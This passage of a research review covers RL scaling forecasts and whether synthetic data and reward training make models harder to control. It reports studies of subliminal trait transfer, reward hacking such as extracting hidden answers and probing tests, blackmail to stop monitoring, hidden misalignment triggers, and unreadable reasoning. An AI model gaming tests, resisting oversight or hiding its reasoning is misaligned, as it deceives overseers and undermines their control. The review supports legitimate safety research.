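The first term, f(L), is the score predicted from the pretraining loss L at a reference amount of reinforcement learning, C_ref. The second term adds g points for each tenfold increase beyond C_ref, where g depends on the number of parameters N and pretraining tokens T. The formula worked well on runs left out of the fit, provided their pretraining loss was known. The same pattern appeared in a billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics, which makes it less likely that the result is specific to chess. But most of the runs were too short to locate a ceiling, and the gains shrank when models had nearly mastered the easier puzzles.

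These results are encouraging, but Khatri et al. and Cheng et al. extended their runs by a factor of only about two or three. Developers have made much larger jumps. OpenAI, for example, increased its compute for reinforcement learning more than tenfold between its reasoning models o1 and o3, according to Khatri et al. Nobody has published a forecast for an increase that large and then checked it.

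Gains from reinforcement learning may also be less regular than gains from pretraining, because the model learns from its own attempts, which change as it improves, rather than from fixed text. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) examines this in Craftax, a survival game, with agents that are not language models. The fitted laws were accurate, but the best results for each amount of compute did not follow one straight-line law throughout training. The paper argues from this that scaling laws need not exist for every reinforcement learning environment.

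### The record at the frontier

A single benchmark is a poor measure of long-term progress because models eventually get almost everything on it right, as GPT-6 Astra did on FrontierMath Tier 4. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes an index that combines nearly 40 benchmarks, so that harder tests can still measure progress as models master the easier ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130 on the index, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150.

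Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. The research organisation METR measures progress by how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that a model can complete. Progress on that measure also sped up, by 40%, in October 2024.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* tested several curves on four measures of progress, scoring each curve on data it had not been fitted to. Three of the measures, including the index and METR's, showed strong evidence of a speed-up, and two separate straight lines predicted the unseen data best. Progress on these measures seems to have moved from one steady pace to a faster one.

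A forecaster extrapolating the old trend from April 2024 would have expected a gain of 16 points in two years, while the new trend gives 30. The 14-point difference is nearly a year of progress at the new pace. A similar mistake may explain why experts have tended to expect too little progress. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts on AI, concluded in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

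The size of the speed-up is less certain than it appears, because the spacing of the index's scores depends on the statistical model. A different scale could show a larger or smaller change of pace. The forum post *General capability* compares the index to IQ, where a rise from 85 to 100 isn't really the same gain in intelligence as a rise from 115 to 130. METR's measure avoids this problem because it is in units of time, which makes its agreement with the index more persuasive.

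The steady trend may also have changed again. Globaia, a website that tracks AI trends, reports METR's November 2026 estimate that progress at one laboratory had about doubled. METR cautioned that the public has to rely on its judgment much more than is ideal, so this is weak evidence for now.

### Did reinforcement learning cause the acceleration?

Reasoning models are an obvious possible explanation for the speed-up. According to Epoch AI, the best index score has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Non-reasoning models therefore show no sign of the speed-up.

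Non-reasoning models are not a fair control group, though. Once reasoning models did better, developers had good reason to give them the best base models and most of the money. A non-reasoning model from 2025 might therefore have been a cheaper product, not the best its developer could make without reasoning training. Comparing the two kinds of model would then overstate the gains from reinforcement learning, because some of the difference would come from pretraining, better data or larger budgets.

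The dates don't quite fit either, because the estimated change in April 2024 came five months before the first reasoning models. But Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* cautions that its method looks for a single break, whereas a real acceleration might be more gradual. If it was, the estimated date could be too early, which weakens this objection.

AI systems that help with research are unlikely to have caused this acceleration, though they could also speed up progress. Popst, commenting on the Alignment Forum, points out that it came at least 18 months before coding models could help researchers much. He suggests that the acceleration may be temporary, because developers were scaling up expensive new methods from very low starting points.

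Published figures make this plausible. Khatri and colleagues calculate that DeepSeek's R1-Zero used 3.75% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. A developer starting from that ratio could increase reinforcement learning compute about 27-fold before it matched pretraining compute, which would take less than two generations at a tenfold increase per generation. After that, reinforcement learning compute could not keep growing much faster than the total compute budget.

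Suppose compute for reinforcement learning grows tenfold a year, then slows to fourfold. If each tenfold increase adds the same number of points, the yearly gain from reinforcement learning drops by 40%. Under the S-curve, the drop would be even larger near the ceiling. The index has not shown such a slowdown, but leading developers rarely disclose how they divide their compute, so outsiders can't tell whether the rapid growth in reinforcement learning compute has ended. Developers could also find methods that raise the ceiling.

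### Less predictable, or only faster?

Some evidence suggests that synthetic data and RLVR make progress harder to predict. New training text can change the relationship between loss and scores, and small choices can change the best performance reinforcement learning can reach. Improvements outside the training subject may not follow the forecast at all. In the Manufactoria experiment, a curve fitted to the long plateau would have predicted failure, but the model suddenly succeeded after it.

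Others could reply that these methods have only changed the slope of the trend. Reinforcement learning produces smooth curves on large sets of similar problems, the pretraining loss helps predict where those curves will end, and the combined index has risen steadily since 2024. Individual scores were often unpredictable in ordinary pretraining too. If only 39% of tasks followed a simple law before anyone added reinforcement learning, an irregular result afterwards isn't evidence that reinforcement learning made scores less predictable.

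The second view is better supported for averages over many problems. Cheng and colleagues found that average scores followed their forecasts more closely than individual benchmarks did, perhaps because some of the irregularities cancel out. But a steady average can hide sudden changes in particular abilities, so someone worried about a model learning to break into computers needs a forecast for that ability. Forecasts also fail when the slope changes unexpectedly. Progress followed a straight line again after 2024, but that doesn't show that anyone could have foreseen the new pace.

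The direction of forecasting errors can help separate the two views. If the new methods only make progress faster, forecasts based on the old trend should nearly all be too low, and updating the slope should fix most of them. If the methods make progress less predictable, forecasts should still miss widely after the update, some too high and others too low. The underestimates that the Forecasting Research Institute describes fit the first pattern, but they don't rule out the second, because they are little evidence of how accurate forecasters are once they know the new slope.

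A direct test would give copies of one base model equal amounts of further pretraining on human text, further pretraining on synthetic text, or reinforcement learning. Before the large runs, researchers would publish a forecast with an error range for each of several dozen tasks, including tasks unlike the training problems. The runs would have to extend at least ten times beyond the data used to fit the forecasts, and researchers would have to repeat some of them to measure chance variation. If the forecast errors were about the same size for all the copies, the new methods would have changed only the slope. Finding out what caused the acceleration of 2024 would also require developers to publish their models' index scores before and after reinforcement learning, and the compute spent on each stage.

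## Whether the gains are harder to control

A model trained on human text picks up human habits, which people know well. When it reasons in writing, it mostly uses ordinary sentences because the people who wrote its data did. Training on text written by other models, or with rewards for correct answers, doesn't hold a model to those habits. The model might acquire traits that nobody can find in its data, learn to cheat on its tests, or reason in ways that people can't follow. Researchers have tested each of these possibilities, and also whether choosing a model's data carefully can make it behave better than a model trained on unselected human text.

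### Traits hidden in unrelated data

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pass on a preference to another model through unrelated data, which they called subliminal learning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual experiment. A teacher model gets the instruction "You love owls" and then continues lists of numbers. The researchers discard any answer that contains anything but numbers and train a student model on the rest. The student starts from the same base model as the teacher and never sees the instruction, yet afterwards it often names the owl as its favourite animal.

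How often a student picks up its teacher's trait depends on the training. Feng and colleagues trained students on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher that loved cats. When training could adjust every parameter, the student named the cat 3% of the time. Another student kept its original parameters and learned only a small add-on, called a low-rank adapter, which restricts how the model can change. With the smallest adapter, it named the cat 87% of the time. Feng and colleagues suspect that the restriction favours simple solutions, and a love of cats may be a simpler explanation of the teacher's numbers than a long list of numerical quirks.

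Some calculus helps to explain why a shared base model matters. Suppose the teacher differs from the base model by a small change Δ in its parameters. Its outputs on number prompts then differ by about JΔ, where J records how strongly each output responds to each parameter. The student starts at the base model. A training step that reduces the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's changes its parameters by ηJᵀJΔ, where η sets the size of the step. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

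Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η‖JΔ‖²,

which can't be negative. So the step never takes the student away from the teacher's change, whatever the prompts are about. The formula doesn't show how far the student moves, or whether the preference comes with it. For a student with a different base model, the argument fails because its parameters don't correspond to the teacher's.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested how much the teacher and student need to share. It used small Pythia models, which come in versions with different starting parameters and orders of training data. Control students trained on numbers from a model with no special preference. The table gives the share of students more likely than every control to name the teacher's animal, and the median rise in that probability among those students. The last row pairs Pythia with OLMo, another family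 of models.

| What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median rise |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting parameters only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of training data only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different families | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer can occur without a shared base model, but it is much weaker. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that number data passed between OLMo and Qwen models transferred none of three animal preferences.

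Part of the hidden signal is simply how often each number appears. When Tang, Anand and Paulo replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn with the same frequencies, 40% to 92% of the effect remained in Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models.

Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, transferred a skill and a form of misconduct from teacher models to student models through unrelated data. They trained a teacher to count letters and had it answer 11,000 unrelated requests. A student trained on those answers improved from 27.3% to 59.8% at counting letters. In another experiment, they made a teacher cheat in a computer chess game that it could not win fairly. A student trained on the teacher's number sequences tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, up from 10.9% before training. The chess student learned from the probabilities that the teacher gave to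 its 32 most likely tokens. These carry much more information than the numbers alone, so ordinary synthetic text might transfer less.

*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) found that a student sometimes acquires a trait similar but not identical to its teacher's. A developer who tests a student only for its teacher's known faults could miss such a trait.

The effect can also be fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained students on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, with a standing instruction saying the student was ChatGPT. With that instruction, one such student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers about favourite animals. Without it, the figure was 13.0%, not far above the 8.9% for an untrained model. They also saw no transfer when training could adjust every parameter, and concluded that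 low-rank adapters cause the effect. That conclusion seems too strong, because Tang, Anand and Paulo did get transfer without an adapter, and Feng and colleagues found that training every parameter can produce the effect but needs far more data.

The risk is greatest when a model trains on text from a version of itself, as in many self-improvement methods. It should be smaller for the rewrites that Roberts and colleagues studied, because the rewriter and the new model had different base models. Hidden influence also doesn't require model-written text. Feng and colleagues describe a method in which the teacher only selects from existing pairs of answers. It keeps the pairs where an instruction such as "You love owls" would most strengthen its preference for the better-rated answer. Training on the selected pairs can transfer the trait.

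### Learning to cheat

Training on checked answers rewards whatever passes the check, including cheating. This cheating, called reward hacking, also makes it hard to measure what a model can do. METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long humans need for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same tools. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others it put code in its trial submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

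The estimate depends on how METR scores these attempts. If cheating counts as failure, which is METR's usual rule, the horizon is 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours. If METR discards them, few long tasks remain, and the estimate is 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. If cheating counts as success, the horizon is over 270 hours. METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It also notes that how prompts and tasks are worded can affect how often a model cheats.

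A 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues found that learning to cheat on programming tests can lead models to misbehave in other ways. They rewarded models for solving programming tasks whose tests could be exploited. The models that learned to cheat also sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to share their developers' aims. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The most reliable countermeasure was inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable. The model still learned to cheat but did not develop the other misbehaviour.

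Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B. They gave 103 programming problems incorrect tests, so that an honest solution would fail. They also gave the model hints about ways to cheat, such as ending the program before the tests ran. By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so nearly every time. These models also scored worse on tests of other misconduct. In one, a model could use blackmail to stop its company from installing a system to monitor it, and in another, it could frame a colleague for breaking the law. Models trained with an inoculation prompt scored about as well as models that had never learned to cheat.

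A simple calculation shows why permission to exploit a faulty test might matter. Suppose a model has learned from its reading that 90% of assistants are honest and 10% are dishonest, and that honest ones exploit a faulty test 1% of the time and dishonest ones 50% of the time. Then about 85% of the assistants that exploit the test are dishonest. If the instructions allow the exploit, both kinds might use it equally often, and only 10% of those that use it would be dishonest. Training doesn't perform this calculation, but it may strengthen whatever character best fits the behaviour it rewards. Jose and Stastny likewise presume that pretraining creates the link between cheating and other misconduct. If so, the spread from one to the other depends on something the model learned from human text.

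Jose and Stastny report that a replication by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute found no measurable benefit from the countermeasure. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that it can also hide the problem. They trained models on examples of misconduct, such as lies, with prompts that made the misconduct acceptable. The models then behaved well on standard questions, but sentences resembling the training prompts could trigger misconduct, even if those sentences meant the opposite. The effect was weaker when the training examples came from the model itself or included reasoning. Both are usual in reinforcement learning, though the researchers did not test it directly.

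Diluting bad examples with good ones had a similar result. When 20% of the training data was insecure code and the rest was harmless conversation, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave almost no harmful answers to ordinary questions. But it gave harmful answers 22.3% of the time when asked to format them as Python code, so a developer who tested it only with ordinary questions would have thought it safe.

### Whether written reasoning can be trusted

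A chain of thought could help people notice a model's plan to cheat before the model carries it out, but only if the reasoning influences the answer and a reader can follow it. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini et al., 2026) measured these two properties separately.

For influence, they cut the reasoning off after *k* tokens, made the model answer immediately, and recorded *p*ₖ, the probability of the answer it had given with the full reasoning. For reasoning of T tokens, the score is

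CIR = (1/T) Σ JS(*p*ₖ, *p*_T).

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. If the model gives its answer a 90% chance throughout its reasoning, the score is zero, and the reasoning may only justify an answer the model had already reached. If the probability stays at 10% until the last line and then jumps to 90%, the score is about 0.5 bits.

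To test whether a reader could follow the reasoning, researchers deleted the answer from it and gave the rest to another model, once with the question and once without. If that model gave the same answer both times, the reasoning counted as sufficient.

The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding only correct answers. The influence of the model's reasoning decreased for 19 kinds of puzzle, and its sufficiency decreased for 17. For example, on puzzles that required a series of changes to a table of numbers, the model became more accurate while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan. Influence and sufficiency both improved reliably only where accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points.

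The poor explanations, though, were mostly for puzzles where the model didn't need to write out any reasoning. Models trained to answer immediately did about as well as those trained with reasoning when both scores ended low, but their accuracy was 18 points lower on average when either score was high. The experiment is therefore not evidence that the model was hiding how it solved problems that required long reasoning, though someone who trusted a poor explanation would still be misled.

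R1-Zero's reasoning also mixed Chinese and English, which is a different problem because a reader who knew both languages could still follow the steps. Edited examples made R1's reasoning easier to read, and Yu and colleagues had similar success with examples written by a model. They chose eight puzzles on which both scores had been close to zero and trained the model on 64 explanations by OpenAI's o3-mini before reinforcement learning. Sufficiency then reached about 0.65, compared with less than 0.1 without the examples, and accuracy was also higher. Adding either measure to the reward also improved the reasoning without lowering accuracy.

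Rewarding a model's reasoning directly is risky because the model could learn to leave out whatever its developers penalise. METR credits OpenAI with avoiding this kind of training and considers it a good sign that GPT-5.6 Sol's misconduct was easy to see. If a later model showed much less misconduct, METR would worry that it had only learned to avoid detection. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that the reasoning of Sol's successor, GPT-6 Astra, is harder to monitor.

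### Choosing data to improve conduct

Staying close to human text is only safe if models learn good conduct from it, but people also write about fraud, lies and machines that deceive their makers. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested what a model learns from writing about AI. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. One trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two trained on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents about AI systems in difficult situations, with the systems behaving well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

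The researchers then gave each model situations with two possible actions, one of which was harmful but would help an AI system gain resources or avoid shutdown. The table gives the percentage of harmful choices. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in the first column but not those in the second.

| Training text | Situations covered | New situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
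| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about bad conduct added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about good conduct added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, and it lowered average scores on seven ability tests by at most four points. Most of the benefit remained when the researchers added the examples only during the last 10% of the base model's training.

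A model that chose at random would pick the harmful action half the time, so the 45% baseline may show that the ordinary model had little preference, not that web text had made it deceitful. Removing discussion of AI still lowered the figure, so the human text did have some harmful influence. Choosing the better of two written options is also much easier than behaving well over a long task.

The effect persisted after ordinary post-training. When both models had received the same post-training and were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model whose earlier training included text about good conduct chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. However, the post-training did not reward bad conduct.

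In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when later training conflicts with documents a model trained on earlier. They invented a world in which a model assigns ships to trade routes, and trained models with up to 110 billion parameters on documents about it. They trained one model on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules, then on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When 164 of the training examples (2%) favoured profit over the charter, that figure fell to 13%, though in conversation the model still endorsed the charter about as often as before.

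Reinforcement learning weakened the effect of reading about the charter, even when the examples did not conflict with the charter. In a 26-billion-parameter model that answered without reasoning, this reading raised charter-following by 34 points after training on examples but only 8 points after reinforcement learning. Models that reasoned first sometimes quoted the charter and then chose profit.

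Jose and Stastny got an even worse result when they replaced the inoculation prompt with synthetic documents. They trained Llama on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find faults in tests. The model adopted this view and defended it in debates. But after it learned to cheat, it scored worse on every measure of misconduct than a model that had never read the documents. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents strengthened the connection between cheating and misconduct instead of breaking it. Documents did have the intended effect when they linked cheating to a particular view of ethics that the model had not already associated with it.

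Synthetic documents therefore seem able to give a model a tendency that lasts when later training doesn't target it, but the tendency does not reliably survive training that rewards something else. Filtering dangerous knowledge, such as instructions for making weapons, out of the training data has a related weakness. It limits what a model can do regardless of the model's tendencies, but only until someone gives the model the missing documents or trains it on them.

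### Synthetic data, rewards or greater ability

These experiments don't suggest that model-written text is harmful in itself. In one version of the letter-counting experiment, a second student trained on the original model's answers to the same 11,000 requests and did not improve at all, so the effect came from what the teacher had learned. Tice and colleagues, and Jose and Stastny, also found that synthetic documents can either improve or worsen a model's conduct.

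Reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily spread misconduct either. When Jose and Stastny fixed the flaws in their tests and repeated the training, the models did not learn to cheat and scored better on conduct. Misconduct can also spread without reward. The models trained on insecure code only imitated examples, as models do when they train on human text.

A model's ability to find flaws in a test is hard to separate from its willingness to exploit them. If two models exploit every flaw they notice, but one notices a flaw in 5% of tasks and the other in 40%, the second will cheat eight times as often without being any more willing to cheat. We can't tell from METR's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol how much of its cheating came from greater skill at finding flaws and how much from training that had rewarded cheating. Pointing out the same flaw to a model before and after reinforcement learning would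 help, because both versions would then know how to cheat and only their willingness could differ.

More capable models don't always behave worse. GPT-6 Astra is more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it received about half as many flags for serious misconduct in a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own programming tasks. OpenAI credits changes ranging from the mix of pretraining data to the grading in reinforcement learning, but doesn't say how much each contributed. Astra also has a different architecture. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that this alarmed them mainly because other companies might develop it further, until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all. That danger would come from the architecture, so it could arise even if people had written all of the model's training text.
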